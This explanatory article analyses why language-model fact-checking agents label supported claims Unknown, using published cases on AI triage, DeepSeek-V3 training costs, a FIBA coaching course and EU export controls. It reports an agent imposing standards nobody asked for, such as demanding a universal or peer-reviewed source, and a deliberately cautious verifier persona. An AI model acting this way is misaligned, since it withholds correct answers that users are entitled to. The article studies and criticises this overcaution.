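# Over-strict verification by language-model fact-checking agents: why supported claims are labelled Unknown

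## How a fact-checking agent reaches true, false or Unknown

Automated fact-checking uses software to test statements against evidence. Today the software is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A fact-checking agent is a language model that searches the web or a stored collection of documents for evidence on a claim, reads what it finds and labels the claim true, false or Unknown. A claim is a single statement that evidence can support or contradict. Unknown means that the evidence doesn't settle whether the claim is true or false. A verifier is any model or program that decides whether evidence supports a claim, including one that is given the evidence and doesn't search for it.

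A fact-checking agent is right to answer Unknown when it cannot settle a claim. But sometimes an agent makes the error of over-strict verification, in which it finds good evidence for a correct claim and still answers Unknown, perhaps because no source states the claim explicitly or because the source looks too minor to rely on. This error happens late in a fairly long procedure, and several different kinds of failure at earlier steps also produce the answer Unknown.

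### From a text to a verdict

*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides fact-checking into claim extraction, evidence retrieval and claim verification. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) divides the later stages further to distinguish failed searches from bad judgements. To illustrate the steps with an invented example, suppose a travel article says: "Lake Orrin is the loveliest water in the north. Its ferries carry bicycles free of charge, and the crossing takes forty minutes."

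The agent starts by extracting claims. It drops the opening sentence, which is an opinion, and splits the other into a claim about bicycles and a claim about the crossing time. It also replaces "its" with the name of the lake, because the later steps may see the claim without the article. The bicycle claim becomes "Ferries on Lake Orrin carry bicycles free of charge." *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) combines a program that finds names, dates and sums of money, a grammatical parser, and a language model instructed to leave out opinions and speculation for this step.

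Next, the agent chooses its search queries. The simplest agent uses the claim itself as its only query, as Lin and colleagues did with Google. In the example, that search finds the fares page of a company named Orrin Line, which reads "Bicycles travel free on all our sailings." A more elaborate agent uses this result to choose its next query. Because other companies might also run ferries on the lake, it searches for the lake's ferry operators and finds a district council page stating that Orrin Line is the only one.

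Whether a search returns the right page depends on how the retrieval program ranks documents. Sparse retrieval ranks a passage by the words it shares with the query. Dense retrieval converts the query and passage into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then compares the lists. Many systems use both. The council page is hard to find from the claim alone because it doesn't mention bicycles. Pavlíček and colleagues make the same point with their own invented claim, that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The only content word the last passage shares with the claim is "France".

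The agent then chooses which passages to keep. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, each search returns at most 40 candidates, and the final packet holds at most eight passages and 16,000 characters. The program repeats the selection whenever new candidates arrive, so a new passage can replace one it had already selected. If the council page is dropped at this point, no later step can restore it.

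The claim and the packet then go to the judge, the part of the verifier that reads the collected evidence and gives the verdict. In *TRUST Agents*, the judge compares the claim with one passage at a time, marks each passage as supporting, contradicting or insufficient, and then combines the marks. If they are mixed or weak, it may abstain by answering Unknown. The judge that Pavlíček and colleagues used reads the whole packet at once and returns a structured reply containing a verdict on the claim, a stance and a confidence for each passage, the passages it relies on, the share of the claim that the evidence covers, and a written justification.

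Some systems stop there. Others apply validation rules, which are checks that an ordinary program runs on the judge's reply. Pavlíček and colleagues used four:

- A verdict of true or false needs at least one passage that the judge itself marked as pointing that way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of true also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
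- Passages that point in opposite directions require a verdict of conflicting evidence, and that verdict requires such passages.
- If the claim reports what someone said or announced, a further model call checks that the cited passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time.

A verdict that fails any of these checks becomes "not enough information". If the judge correctly labels the ferry claim true, but gives the fares page a confidence of 0.55 and marks the council page as neutral, the program changes the verdict to Unknown.

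### The three verdicts and where they came from

Systems use different labels. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose agent checks the statements in long AI-written reports, uses Right, Wrong and Unknown. *TRUST Agents* uses true, false and uncertain. Most datasets use supported, refuted and "not enough information", often shortened to NEI, but *MiniVer-V* (2026), a collection of short-video claims, uses "insufficient" for the third label.

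A judge can easily label a claim false instead of Unknown when the evidence simply doesn't address it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, therefore instructs its judge to answer "refuted" only when the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with the claim. A claim that gives 1850 as a founding date is refuted if the evidence gives 1920, but the verdict is "insufficient" if the evidence gives no date.

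The three-way scheme became standard through *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that people wrote by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Annotators labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words true and false because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. Like today's agents, their baseline program retrieved documents, selected sentences and classified the claim against them. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) instead used 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, with evidence from the web. It added a fourth label for conflicting evidence and for claims that mislead by leaving out context. It also came with a store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim, and *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares programs that use that store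 with others that search the live web. Agents such as the one in *DeepResearchEval* no longer use a fixed store.

The two datasets have different rules for when to use Unknown, and both sets of guidelines discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian." Thorne and colleagues (2018) had found annotators choosing the right label on insufficient evidence, so they asked them to err on the side of caution. Under their guidelines, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim, because a person can hold two citizenships. The label should be NotEnoughInfo unless the evidence is more explicit, for example that Canada had denied her citizenship. Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023) let annotators choose refuted, because so little of the large amount of information available about Shakira connects her with Canada that a secret Canadian nationality is extremely unlikely. An agent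 that answers Unknown for this claim is therefore correct under the 2018 guidelines but too cautious under the 2023 ones.

### Four situations behind one verdict

Sometimes Unknown is the right answer because no evidence exists. If the article had said that the Lake Orrin ferries carried bicycles free in 1911, and the company's records had burned, no amount of searching would verify the claim. Scientific claims can have the same problem. *DeepFact* (2026), which presents an agent for checking research reports, notes that such an agent can only review existing literature and cannot run the experiment needed to settle a question that studies haven't addressed or disagree on.

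In other cases the evidence exists, but the agent does not find it or drops it during selection. The judge is then right to abstain given the evidence it receives, though the agent as a whole has failed. This was the main weakness of early systems. When Thorne and colleagues examined 961 faulty outputs of their 2018 baseline, retrieval had found no correct evidence in 58% of them, and the system had misclassified a claim despite suitable evidence in only 14%. An agent may be unable to tell whether its search failed or no evidence exists. For example, AVeriTeC includes the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. An annotator who finds no earlier curfew cannot rule out that there was one whose records were never put online.

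Unknown is also correct when the agent finds relevant evidence that doesn't settle the claim. The fares page might cover weekdays only, or the company might sail on a different lake. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document showing that the president ate at a restaurant on a Friday, which neither supports nor refutes the claim that the president ate at one on a Tuesday.

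The remaining situation is over-strictness. The judge has both pages about Lake Orrin, which together settle the claim, but it still answers Unknown because the fares page comes from a single company and no national transport authority confirms it. *Debating Truth* (2025) reports this kind of behaviour in a system where two models argue over a claim and a third, the moderator, decides. Without special training, the moderator often chose a neutral verdict even when the evidence was sufficient. Training on example debates cut its false positive rate for "not enough evidence" from 25.0% to 0.4%. The suggested cause is reluctance to contradict either debater, which would not apply to a judge working alone. Excess caution can also be part of the design. One of the verifier personas in *TRUST Agents*, the "Strict Legalist", prefers government, academic and major news sources and hesitates when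 there are few independent confirmations. Gaddam and colleagues themselves warn that a cautious verifier may abstain too often.

The label alone does not show these differences. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of how language models use neutral verdicts, the instructions assign NOT_ENOUGH_INFO when the evidence is "absent or insufficient". The AVeriTeC guidelines likewise use one label both when a search for evidence fails and when part of a claim remains unsettled. Finding out why an agent answered Unknown therefore requires examining the passages it had. Pavlíček and colleagues trace the evidence that human annotators had identified, checking whether it was in the store, whether the search returned it, whether it survived selection, and how the judge assessed it. They also record whether the judge abstained by itself or a validation rule overturned its verdict. They acknowledge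 that this tracing is limited, because a passage the annotators never marked may be enough to settle a claim.

### Three questions a verifier may be answering

Whether a verdict is too strict also depends on what the verifier was supposed to find out, and "is this claim supported?" can mean at least three things.

Checking a claim can mean asking whether a particular source supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this precisely. A statement *s* is attributable to a source passage *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The source need not contain the statement word for word. For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, the statement that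 he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to that passage. The test deliberately leaves out whether the passage is true, which would require a separate judgement of the source's quality.

Programs that check citations test whether a source supports a claim. The prompt in *SEVA* (2026) covers only whether the claim is attributable to the source, and a claim about 12 countries fails when the source gives eight. Some citation checkers give only a yes or a no, which removes the difference between false and Unknown. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), for example, a score of 0 covers facts that the page contradicts, facts missing from the page and facts that the checker cannot verify.

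A looser test is whether a text makes the claim likely. Research on textual entailment, the relation between a text and what follows from it, has long used this test. In *Language Models as Fact Checkers?*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2020) say that one sentence entails another if a typical human reader would infer from it that the second is most likely true. Walden and colleagues say that a set of sentences supports a claim if it would give a reader more reason to believe the claim, all else equal. They score support from -1, when the sentences fully refute the claim, to 1, when the claim must be true if the sentences are. Because support in this sense comes in degrees, someone has to set the standard of proof, which is the amount of support needed for a verdict of true.

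Finally, a verifier may check whether the claim is true in the world. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a study of how false documents mislead research agents, a judge uses its own memory and live web search to decide whether a document's central claim is "real". It is told to lean towards "real" if it finds a genuine source that materially supports the claim. The wording of any one page matters less here, and the reliability of the source matters more. Wang and colleagues built their agent around this question because checking citations shows only whether the cited source backs a statement, and a statement with that backing can still be false.

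For the ferry claim, the questions of attribution and truth have different answers. The fares page alone does not quite state that ferries on Lake Orrin carry bicycles free, because it covers only the company's own sailings, but it makes the claim likely. Together with the council page, it gives good reason to call the claim true, unless the fares have since changed. A satirical blog that printed the claim word for word would pass the attribution test but would not show that the claim is true. Confusing these questions is one cause of over-strictness. A judge asked whether a claim is true instead requires a page that states it outright, and answers Unknown when there is none.

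### Counting the two kinds of error

Researchers score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which people usually assign. A false rejection is a supported claim that the verifier does not label as supported, and a false acceptance is an unsupported claim that it labels as supported. Here, "unsupported" covers claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it leaves open. The following counts are invented.

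| Reference label | Verdict true | Verdict Unknown | Verdict false | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supported | 90 | 26 | 4 | 120 |
| Unsupported | 8 | 40 | 32 | 80 |

This verifier makes 30 false rejections (26 + 4) and 8 false acceptances. Its recall, the share of supported claims that it labels as supported, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Its specificity, the share of unsupported claims that it does not label as supported, is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Not all 26 supported claims labelled Unknown result from over-strictness. If the decisive passages reached the judge in only 16 of them, the other 10 are failures of search or selection, which a more lenient judge would not fix.

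Both recall and specificity are needed, since a verifier that answers Unknown to everything has a specificity of 100% and a recall of zero. Lee and colleagues tested several programs built on BERT, an early language model, on FEVER claims without any search, and two of them came close to opposite extremes. One recovered 9% of the supported claims and the other 92%. Because the classes in the test were of equal size, specificity can be calculated from the reported precision (the share of "supported" verdicts that are correct). It is about 94% for the first program and about 34% for the second. That the first rejected almost everything while the second accepted most claims can't be seen from their overall accuracies, which were 38% and 49%.

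## Two correct claims about medical triage that an agent labelled Unknown

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Virtual triage programs, also known as symptom checkers, do this online by asking about a person's symptoms and recommending staying at home, seeing a doctor or going to an emergency department. Wang and colleagues published two claims about AI triage that they considered correct but their fact-checking agent had labelled Unknown. They attributed both labels to an overly strict standard of proof. They also published three cases in which human experts had accepted a claim, the agent had not, and a later review agreed with the agent. Other sources support some of these five rulings better than others.

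### The agent and its instructions

The agent checks reports from commercial "deep research" systems, which search the web and write up what they find. It runs on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, inside an open-source framework called MiroFlow. The same model first splits each report into parts. The agent then receives one part at a time, with the question the report was meant to answer, and picks out claims about details such as numbers, dates, events and people. Wang and colleagues instruct it to focus on the core claims that anyone could check, to search before judging them, and to collect evidence "from reliable sources whenever possible".

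The agent has three tools: a Google search that returns ten results, a web page reader and a Wikipedia reader. It can take up to 30 turns for each part of the report, so a part with many claims leaves fewer searches for each one. The settings allow ten tool calls per turn, but the instructions limit the agent to one call per step.

The instructions define the three labels as follows:

- Right: the statement "matches reliable public information".
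- Wrong: reliable sources contradict the statement, or it mixes accurate and inaccurate content.
- Unknown: the statement "lacks sufficient relevant information", or some of its details are correct but others "can't be verified".

One false detail therefore makes the whole claim Wrong, and one unverifiable detail makes it Unknown. The definitions don't specify what counts as "reliable" or "sufficient". They also don't require a peer-reviewed source, a government source, or a single source that covers every case.

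The agent doesn't always apply the definitions as written. It checked a report's claim that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet equipment, the most advanced kind, and had gone on to mass-produce 5-nanometre chips. The agent confirmed the first half, found no reliable confirmation of the second, and answered Wrong. Under the definitions, a claim that is half confirmed and half unverified should be labelled Unknown.

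For each claim, the agent returns a verdict, the evidence with an excerpt from each source, and a written explanation. The explanations show why it labelled the two triage claims Unknown.

### How the reviewers settled disagreements

To test the agent, Wang and colleagues had four experts label 80 statements. They counted both Wrong and Unknown as negative, so the comparison covers only whether a statement was labelled Right. The agent agreed with the experts on 73% of the statements. One human expert, assisted by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then re-examined 20 disagreements and found the agent correct in 14 and the original experts correct in the other six. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agent's exhaustive searching and suggest that the agent approaches human performance.

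Agreement on 73% of 80 statements means 58 agreements and 22 disagreements, but the paper accounts for only 20 of the disagreements. If every verdict that the agent and the experts shared was correct, the agent was right on at least 72 of the 80 statements, or 90%. But nobody re-examined the shared verdicts, so a statement that both sides misjudged still counts as correct. Reviewing only the disagreements can therefore raise the agent's score but never lower it. Twenty cases are also very few. The agent was right in 14 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in such disagreements runs from about 46% to 88%.

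A single reviewer could overrule the earlier experts with help from GPT-5.2, which was made by the same company as the agent's own model. Related models may well share tendencies, such as treating a detail they haven't found as unverifiable. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the reviewer knew which verdict came from the agent, what GPT-5.2 contributed, or how often the four experts agreed.

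In all five published disagreements, the experts answered Right and the agent answered Wrong or Unknown. Wang and colleagues don't report how many disagreements went the other way, but they write that over-strict verdicts occur "only occasionally". The two triage claims are among the six disagreements that the reviewer decided against the agent, so by the reviewer's count over-strictness affected between two and six of the 80 statements, or 2.5% to 7.5%. The rate among supported claims, the only ones over-strictness can affect, must be higher, but it can't be calculated because Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 80 statements were supported.

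### People who had not planned to see a doctor

The first claim was that AI-based virtual triage effectively identifies people who may have a life-threatening condition but had not at first intended to seek professional care. The agent listed two pieces of evidence. One, attributed to the medical journal *BMJ*, was that symptom checkers show "widely variable performance": some identify urgent conditions, but their sensitivity (the share of urgent cases they catch) and safety vary by tool and condition. The other, from the PubMed Central archive of medical papers, was that AI triage systems show promise for making emergency departments more efficient but still need rigorous testing at several centres and standardised reporting of outcomes.

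The agent acknowledged individual examples of digital triage flagging urgent conditions, but called the claim "broad and unconditional" and answered Unknown because it "lacks a single, universal supporting source". The experts had labelled the claim Right, and the reviewer agreed. According to the ruling, the agent should not have required a universal source, and the evidence it had retrieved was sufficient.

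The objection to the agent's reasoning is sound. Research on medical software usually tests particular products on particular groups of patients, so one source is unlikely to cover every product and setting. A reader can also take the claim to describe what such programs typically do, rather than what all of them do.

It is less clear that the evidence was sufficient. Neither excerpt mentions people who had not intended to seek care, which is the most distinctive part of the claim, and the *BMJ* excerpt gives as much reason to doubt the claim as to believe it. A careful reader with only these two excerpts might also answer Unknown, though for a better reason than the agent's.

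Wang and colleagues don't name the source of the claim, but its wording closely matches the subject of *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection* (Gellert, Kabat-Karabon and colleagues, 2024), which addresses people's intentions directly. Gellert and colleagues, most of whom work for Infermedica, used records from the company's symptom checker, Symptomate. Symptomate asks users what they plan to do about their symptoms before it asks about the symptoms themselves.

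Gellert and colleagues started with 3,022,882 interviews from March 2022 to June 2023. They selected those in which the program's top-ranked condition required emergency care and had an estimated probability of at least 90%. They also required at least 300 interviews per condition and a minimum national death rate, and they excluded Covid-19. Five conditions remained, with 12,101 interviews in which users had stated their intentions.

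| Condition the program ranked first | Interviews | Planned no professional care | Planned no emergency care |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumonia | 4,873 | 42.5% | 65.8% |
| Asthma attack | 3,730 | 39.6% | 63.4% |
| Heart attack | 2,189 | 32.3% | 54.4% |
| Stroke | 783 | 27.6% | 52.4% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 526 | 36.5% | 53.0% |
| All five | 12,101 | 38.5% | 61.5% |

The middle column covers people who planned to do nothing or to look after themselves at home. The last column adds those who planned to see a doctor outside an emergency department. Because Symptomate is designed to err towards caution, Gellert and colleagues also reduced these shares by 13%, the proportion of its emergency referrals that an internal Infermedica analysis had found unnecessary. This lowered the overall figures to 33.5% and 53.5%.

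The study therefore measured what people had planned to do before the program told them that they might need emergency care. It did not establish whether they were ill, because the users were anonymous and Gellert and colleagues could not follow them to a diagnosis. The study also left out anyone with one of these conditions whom the program failed to flag. As evidence of accuracy, they rely on other work, including a comparison on written test cases in which Symptomate gave safe recommendations 97.8% of the time. They conclude cautiously that virtual triage "may offer" a means of early detection and that the next step is clinical confirmation.

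The study doesn't show whether the advice changed anyone's behaviour either, because too few users answered the question about their plans afterwards. In an earlier survey of virtual triage users, *A multinational survey of patient utilization*, 27.9% said they would follow a recommendation that differed from their original plan. But the claim is only about identifying people, so it can be true even if many of them ignore the advice.

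Whether Unknown was too strict depends largely on what "effective" means. If it means that virtual triage regularly flags people who had no plan to seek care, the study supports the claim for one widely used product. If it means that the program raises few false alarms and misses few cases, the study doesn't settle the main question and Unknown is defensible. The agent didn't draw this distinction. The study is also missing from the agent's published evidence list, so part of the failure may be that its search didn't find it.

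### The price of a basic triage system

The second claim was that "Technology procurement for basic AI triage systems ranges from $50,000 to $200,000." The agent listed four pieces of evidence. Three came from software companies and gave prices for AI in healthcare generally. Biz4Group put the cost at $50,000 to more than $1 million, ITRex Group at $40,000 for a simple system and $100,000 or much more for a comprehensive one, and Aalpha at $50,000 to $300,000 for small clinics. The fourth gave exactly the claimed range for basic AI triage systems, depending on how much customisation the buyer needs.

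The agent considered the range plausible for certain deployments but answered Unknown because peer-reviewed or governmental sources had not established it as "a general or authoritative standard". The experts had answered Right, and the reviewer again agreed with them because the original source explicitly reports the range.

The agent's instructions don't call for peer-reviewed or governmental sources. The price of commercial software is more likely to appear in vendors' price lists, contracts and industry surveys than in such sources. An agent that accepts only government figures will label most claims about prices Unknown, however well other sources support them.

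However, the agent gave the source of the fourth piece of evidence as "Provided Part", and Wang and colleagues use "part" in their instructions to mean the section of the report being checked. The only item that gives the claimed range therefore appears to be the report's own text, which can't count as evidence for itself. The other three items don't give a price for triage systems.

The published case doesn't identify the "original source", so it's unclear whether the ruling is circular. It is circular if the source is the report itself. If the source is a web page that the report cited and the reviewer opened, the ruling had some independent support.

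Even a genuine outside source, such as a vendor's page that gives the range, might show only what that vendor reports. It would be weaker evidence of what buyers pay across the market. *DeepFact* warns that a cited source may also be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Wang and colleagues built their agent to look beyond citations, yet this claim was ruled correct because a source contains it.

Other prices suggest that the range is reasonable as a rough estimate. AWS Marketplace's *Mediktor AI Triage* listing gives a base fee of $120,000 for a 12-month contract, which falls inside the range, but this is the price of one product and recurs if the buyer renews. Biz4Group's *How to Develop an AI ER Triage Chatbot* (2026) puts the cost of developing a chatbot for emergency-room triage at $15,000 to $150,000 or more. This lower estimate comes from one of the companies the agent had cited, although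 it is for building a system rather than buying a finished one. A reader could accept the claim as a rough idea of the cost but could not rely on it to find the lowest price on the market.

### Three verdicts that the reviewer upheld

One claim on which the reviewer sided with the agent was that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, "was trained for approximately $5.6 million using 2,788M H800 GPU hours". A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, here Nvidia's H800. The experts had accepted the claim, but the agent answered Wrong because the developers' paper gives 2.788 million hours, and "2,788M" means 2,788 million, a thousand times as many.

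This verdict is clearly correct. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the company DeepSeek-AI, gives a total of 2,788 thousand GPU hours. On the company's cluster of 2,048 processors, 2,788 million hours would have taken about 155 years. That many hours would also have cost about $5.6 billion at the report's assumed rental price of $2 per hour, which doesn't match the price in the claim.

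But the agent also wrongly asserted that the $5.6 million figure was a community estimate that did not appear in the paper. The paper gives a total cost of $5.576 million in both a table and the text, and notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The reviewer's ruling addresses the unit error but not this mistake. If the report had given the hours correctly, this mistake could have led the agent to reject a claim that the developers' paper supports.

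The next claim was about the FIBA Europe Coaching Certificate, a course run by the European branch of the International Basketball Federation. The report described it as a two-year, "mentorship-intensive" programme run by elite European coaches for coaches of players aged 15 to 20. The agent answered Unknown because some sources described a three-year programme and none it found confirmed the age range or the phrase "mentorship-intensive". The reviewer agreed, writing that official descriptions do not specify the age range and that sources disagree about the length.

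An official letter does specify those ages. FIBA Europe (2024) wrote to invite national federations to nominate coaches for the 2025–2027 course, and said it holds the clinics alongside its under-16, under-18 and under-20 championships. The aim is to follow the development of "young players between the age of 15 and 20" over two years and three competitions. The letter dates from December 2024, more than eight months before Wang and colleagues began collecting the reports.

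It also explains the apparent conflict about length. Coaches attend one clinic each summer in 2025, 2026 and 2027. The first and last are two years apart, so a writer could reasonably call this either a two-year or a three-year programme. The agent's evidence for three years matches an old FIBA news item introducing the class of 2017–2019. The agent's first piece of evidence was the opening sentence of FIBA's page on the certificate. Further down, that page gives the length as two years and names Svetislav Pesic, who has coached teams to several European and world titles, as the programme's mentor.

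The age range has changed over time. Basketball England's *Invitation to apply for FIBA Europe Coaching Certificate (FECC) 2019-2021* gives the players' ages as 14 to 18, so an agent that found only older pages would have had good reason to hesitate. But the claim gives the correct ages and length for the course that was running when the deep research systems wrote their reports. Only "mentorship-intensive" is a matter of opinion. The experts' original label, Right, was better than the ruling that replaced it.

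The last claim was that Dutch and EU-wide measures had broadened export controls on chip-making equipment. Its examples were immersion DUV tools, which use deep ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon, and EUV pellicles, which are thin films that protect the patterned masks in more advanced machines. The agent confirmed that the Netherlands had extended its licence requirements to immersion DUV tools in September 2024. It found no EU document that added EUV pellicles to the common control list "by the relevant time frame", and answered Unknown. The reviewer agreed that the evidence covered the Dutch measures but not the EU-wide ones.

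This ruling is correct for the period when the systems wrote their reports, but the EU extended its controls soon afterwards. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), dated 8 September 2025, amended the list of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses). Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists lithography equipment and EUV pellicles among the additions. The regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 14 November, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. By then Wang and colleagues had collected all their reports, most of them by 8 September and the last on 10 November.

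The regulation had been public for two months when their paper came out in January 2026. An agent that checked the same sentence that day, ignoring when the report was written, would have found the EU document that was missing before. A verdict on a claim about current rules therefore needs a date.

### Missing details and missing authority

The two groups of cases differ most clearly in what the agent found lacking. In the three that the reviewer upheld, the agent named specific details: the number of GPU hours, the players' ages and the length of the course, and the EU-wide control on pellicles. Each objection makes clear what evidence would change the verdict. FIBA Europe's letter already contained that evidence for the coaching certificate, and the evidence for the export controls appeared a few months later.

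In the triage cases, the agent required a source that covered all virtual triage and a peer-reviewed or governmental standard for prices. Another good study of one program, or another vendor's price list, would not have met those requirements, so more searching was unlikely to have helped.

This difference helps identify over-strict reasoning, but it does not reliably separate wrong verdicts from right ones. The agent's explanation for the coaching certificate was specific and reasonable, yet the claim was correct in every detail that anyone could check. Its explanation for the first triage claim was poor, yet the evidence it listed did leave out an essential part of that claim. It rejected the DeepSeek claim for one good reason and one false one. The agent also writes its explanations in a final summary after the search has ended, so they may not describe what led it to the verdict.

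The count also changes if the experts were right about the coaching certificate. The reviewer should then have sided with the agent in 13 of the 20 disagreements (65%) and with the experts in seven. Over-strictness would only partly explain the agent's label, because the agent apparently never found the letter with the players' ages. But it quoted a page that gives the course length as two years and still treated the length as unsettled. Wang and colleagues have published only five of the 20 disagreements, so nobody outside the project can check the other 15 rulings in the same way.

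## When a specific source is enough to support a claim

Wang and colleagues' agent called the first triage claim "broad and unconditional", although the sentence contained no "all" or "every". Like many claims, it named a category without specifying how many of its members it covered. A judge has to interpret how many members such a claim covers before deciding whether a study of one product is enough, and different interpretations lead to different verdicts.

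### Four readings of a plain sentence

Take the invented claim "Delivery robots reduce the distance nurses walk." A reader can understand it in at least four ways:

- Universal: every delivery robot reduces the distance.
- Existential: some delivery robots reduce it.
- Modal: delivery robots can reduce it.
- Generic: delivery robots, as a kind of machine, reduce it, though there may be exceptions.

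Only the universal reading needs evidence that covers every case, such as a complete survey. Several narrow sources can also do this together, as the fares page and the council page did for the ferries on Lake Orrin. Even a large sample of successes can't prove a universal claim, and one counterexample refutes it.

One genuine case is enough to support an existential claim, and failures elsewhere don't count against it. Refuting the claim requires showing that there are no cases at all, so a search that finds none usually justifies Unknown rather than false.

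One case also supports a modal claim, which says that something can happen, because the case shows that it is possible. But a modal claim can be true before there are any cases. A load test can show that a robot can carry 50 kilograms even if no hospital has used it to carry that much. An obstacle, such as a motor that is too weak, counts against such a claim. The phrase "can range from" adds two end points, and a source supports it by documenting cases near both. A single price in the middle of a range, like the one in the second triage claim, shows little about either end. A price outside the range refutes the claim only if the writer meant that nothing falls outside it.

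The generic reading is harder to define. A generic is a statement that a kind of thing has a property, without specifying how many of its members have it. Lemeire's *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* points out that scientists often use generics, such as "Americans overestimate social class mobility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* uses examples to show that no ordinary quantity word expresses what a generic means. People accept "ravens are black" despite the occasional albino, "ducks lay eggs" although only mature females do, and "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1% of ticks carry it. Yet they reject "humans are right-handed" although more than 90% of humans are.

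Philosophers commonly write the generic "ravens are black" as Gen *x* [Raven(*x*)] [Black(*x*)]. The first bracket picks out what the sentence is about, the second gives the property, and Gen is an operator in the place of a word such as "always" or "usually". Philosophers disagree about what Gen means, partly because people accept some generics about striking or dangerous properties that very few members of the kind have. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has studied these generics, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example "pit bulls attack children".

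No percentage settles a generic claim. Evidence supports the claim by showing that the property is characteristic of the kind, for example because typical members have the property under varied conditions, or because the way they work explains it. An exception alone doesn't refute the claim, but evidence that the cases studied were unusual, or that something else produced the result, counts against it.

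A judge can't choose a reading just because it is the easiest to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two tests that separate generic statements from existential ones. The first is to add "usually", which barely changes the meaning of "tigers are striped", a generic statement, but greatly changes that of "tigers are on the front lawn", an existential one. The second is to replace the subject with a wider category. The existential statement stays true, because if tigers are on the lawn, animals are on the lawn. The generic statement becomes false, because animals in general aren't striped.

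The claim about delivery robots behaves like the generic in both tests. Adding "usually" hardly changes its meaning, and the claim doesn't imply that machines in general reduce the distance nurses walk. A judge that accepted the claim because one robot had worked somewhere would be too lenient.

### One claim against two sources

Consider a made-up example in which the agent finds two sources. One is a trial of a robot called the Portmule in 12 hospitals. Nurses walked less in every hospital, by 6% to 24%. The other is a report from a thirteenth hospital, which bought a different make of robot. Its nurses walked as far as before because they had to meet the robot at the lift.

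| Reading | What the trial adds | What the report adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every delivery robot reduces the distance | Successes, which can't prove it | A counterexample | False |
| Delivery robots, as a kind, reduce it | Success for one make in varied hospitals | An exception, or a sign that makes differ | Unknown |
| Some delivery robots reduce it | A genuine case | Nothing | True |
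| Delivery robots can reduce it | A genuine case | Nothing | True |

Unknown is the right verdict on the generic reading because one make worked, another didn't, and neither source shows which is typical. Trials of three or four more makes could be enough to decide the claim. The judge is right to require more evidence, but it doesn't need one source that covers every robot.

If the claim is that the saving "can range from nothing to 24%", the two sources together support it. The reported failure, which refuted the universal reading, is now evidence for the lower end of the range.

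Evidence often differs in scope from the claim it is used to check. In *SciFact-Open*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) searched 500,000 research abstracts for evidence on scientific claims. Annotators compared the scope of the claim and the evidence in 206 claim-abstract pairs. The scope matched in 115 pairs. The evidence was narrower than the claim in 53, broader in 18, and about something closely related in the other 20.

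One claim was that teaching hospitals provide better care than non-teaching hospitals, but the abstract reported longer survival only for women with gynaecological cancers. Similar differences between a general claim and narrower evidence also explained many apparent contradictions. Among 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had evidence on both sides. One of these was that alcohol reduces the risk of cancer. Most of the evidence contradicted it, but one abstract suggested that alcohol may reduce the risk of thyroid cancer.

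### How language models read generics

A judge that reads generic claims ("Cats are cute") as universal ones ("All cats are cute") will treat every exception as a refutation and every limited study as insufficient. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested whether 28 language models confuse the two. They asked whether "Chuck is cute" follows by deduction from "Chuck is a cat" combined with each claim. It follows from the universal claim but not from the generic one, because Chuck may be an exception. On 20 questions of this form, the models on average answered yes 74.9% of the time for the generic and 74.8% for the universal.

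Kirkpatrick and Sterken acknowledge that some of the models may simply have tended to answer yes. The best models were also more than 96% accurate across 15 uncontroversial patterns of reasoning when asked whether a conclusion was a reasonable inference, rather than whether it strictly followed. But among models that scored above 75%, telling them to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. A recurring mistake in the written reasoning was to treat exceptions as counterexamples to a generic. This is a concern for fact-checking agents, which usually reason before they answer. However, the models tested were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better.

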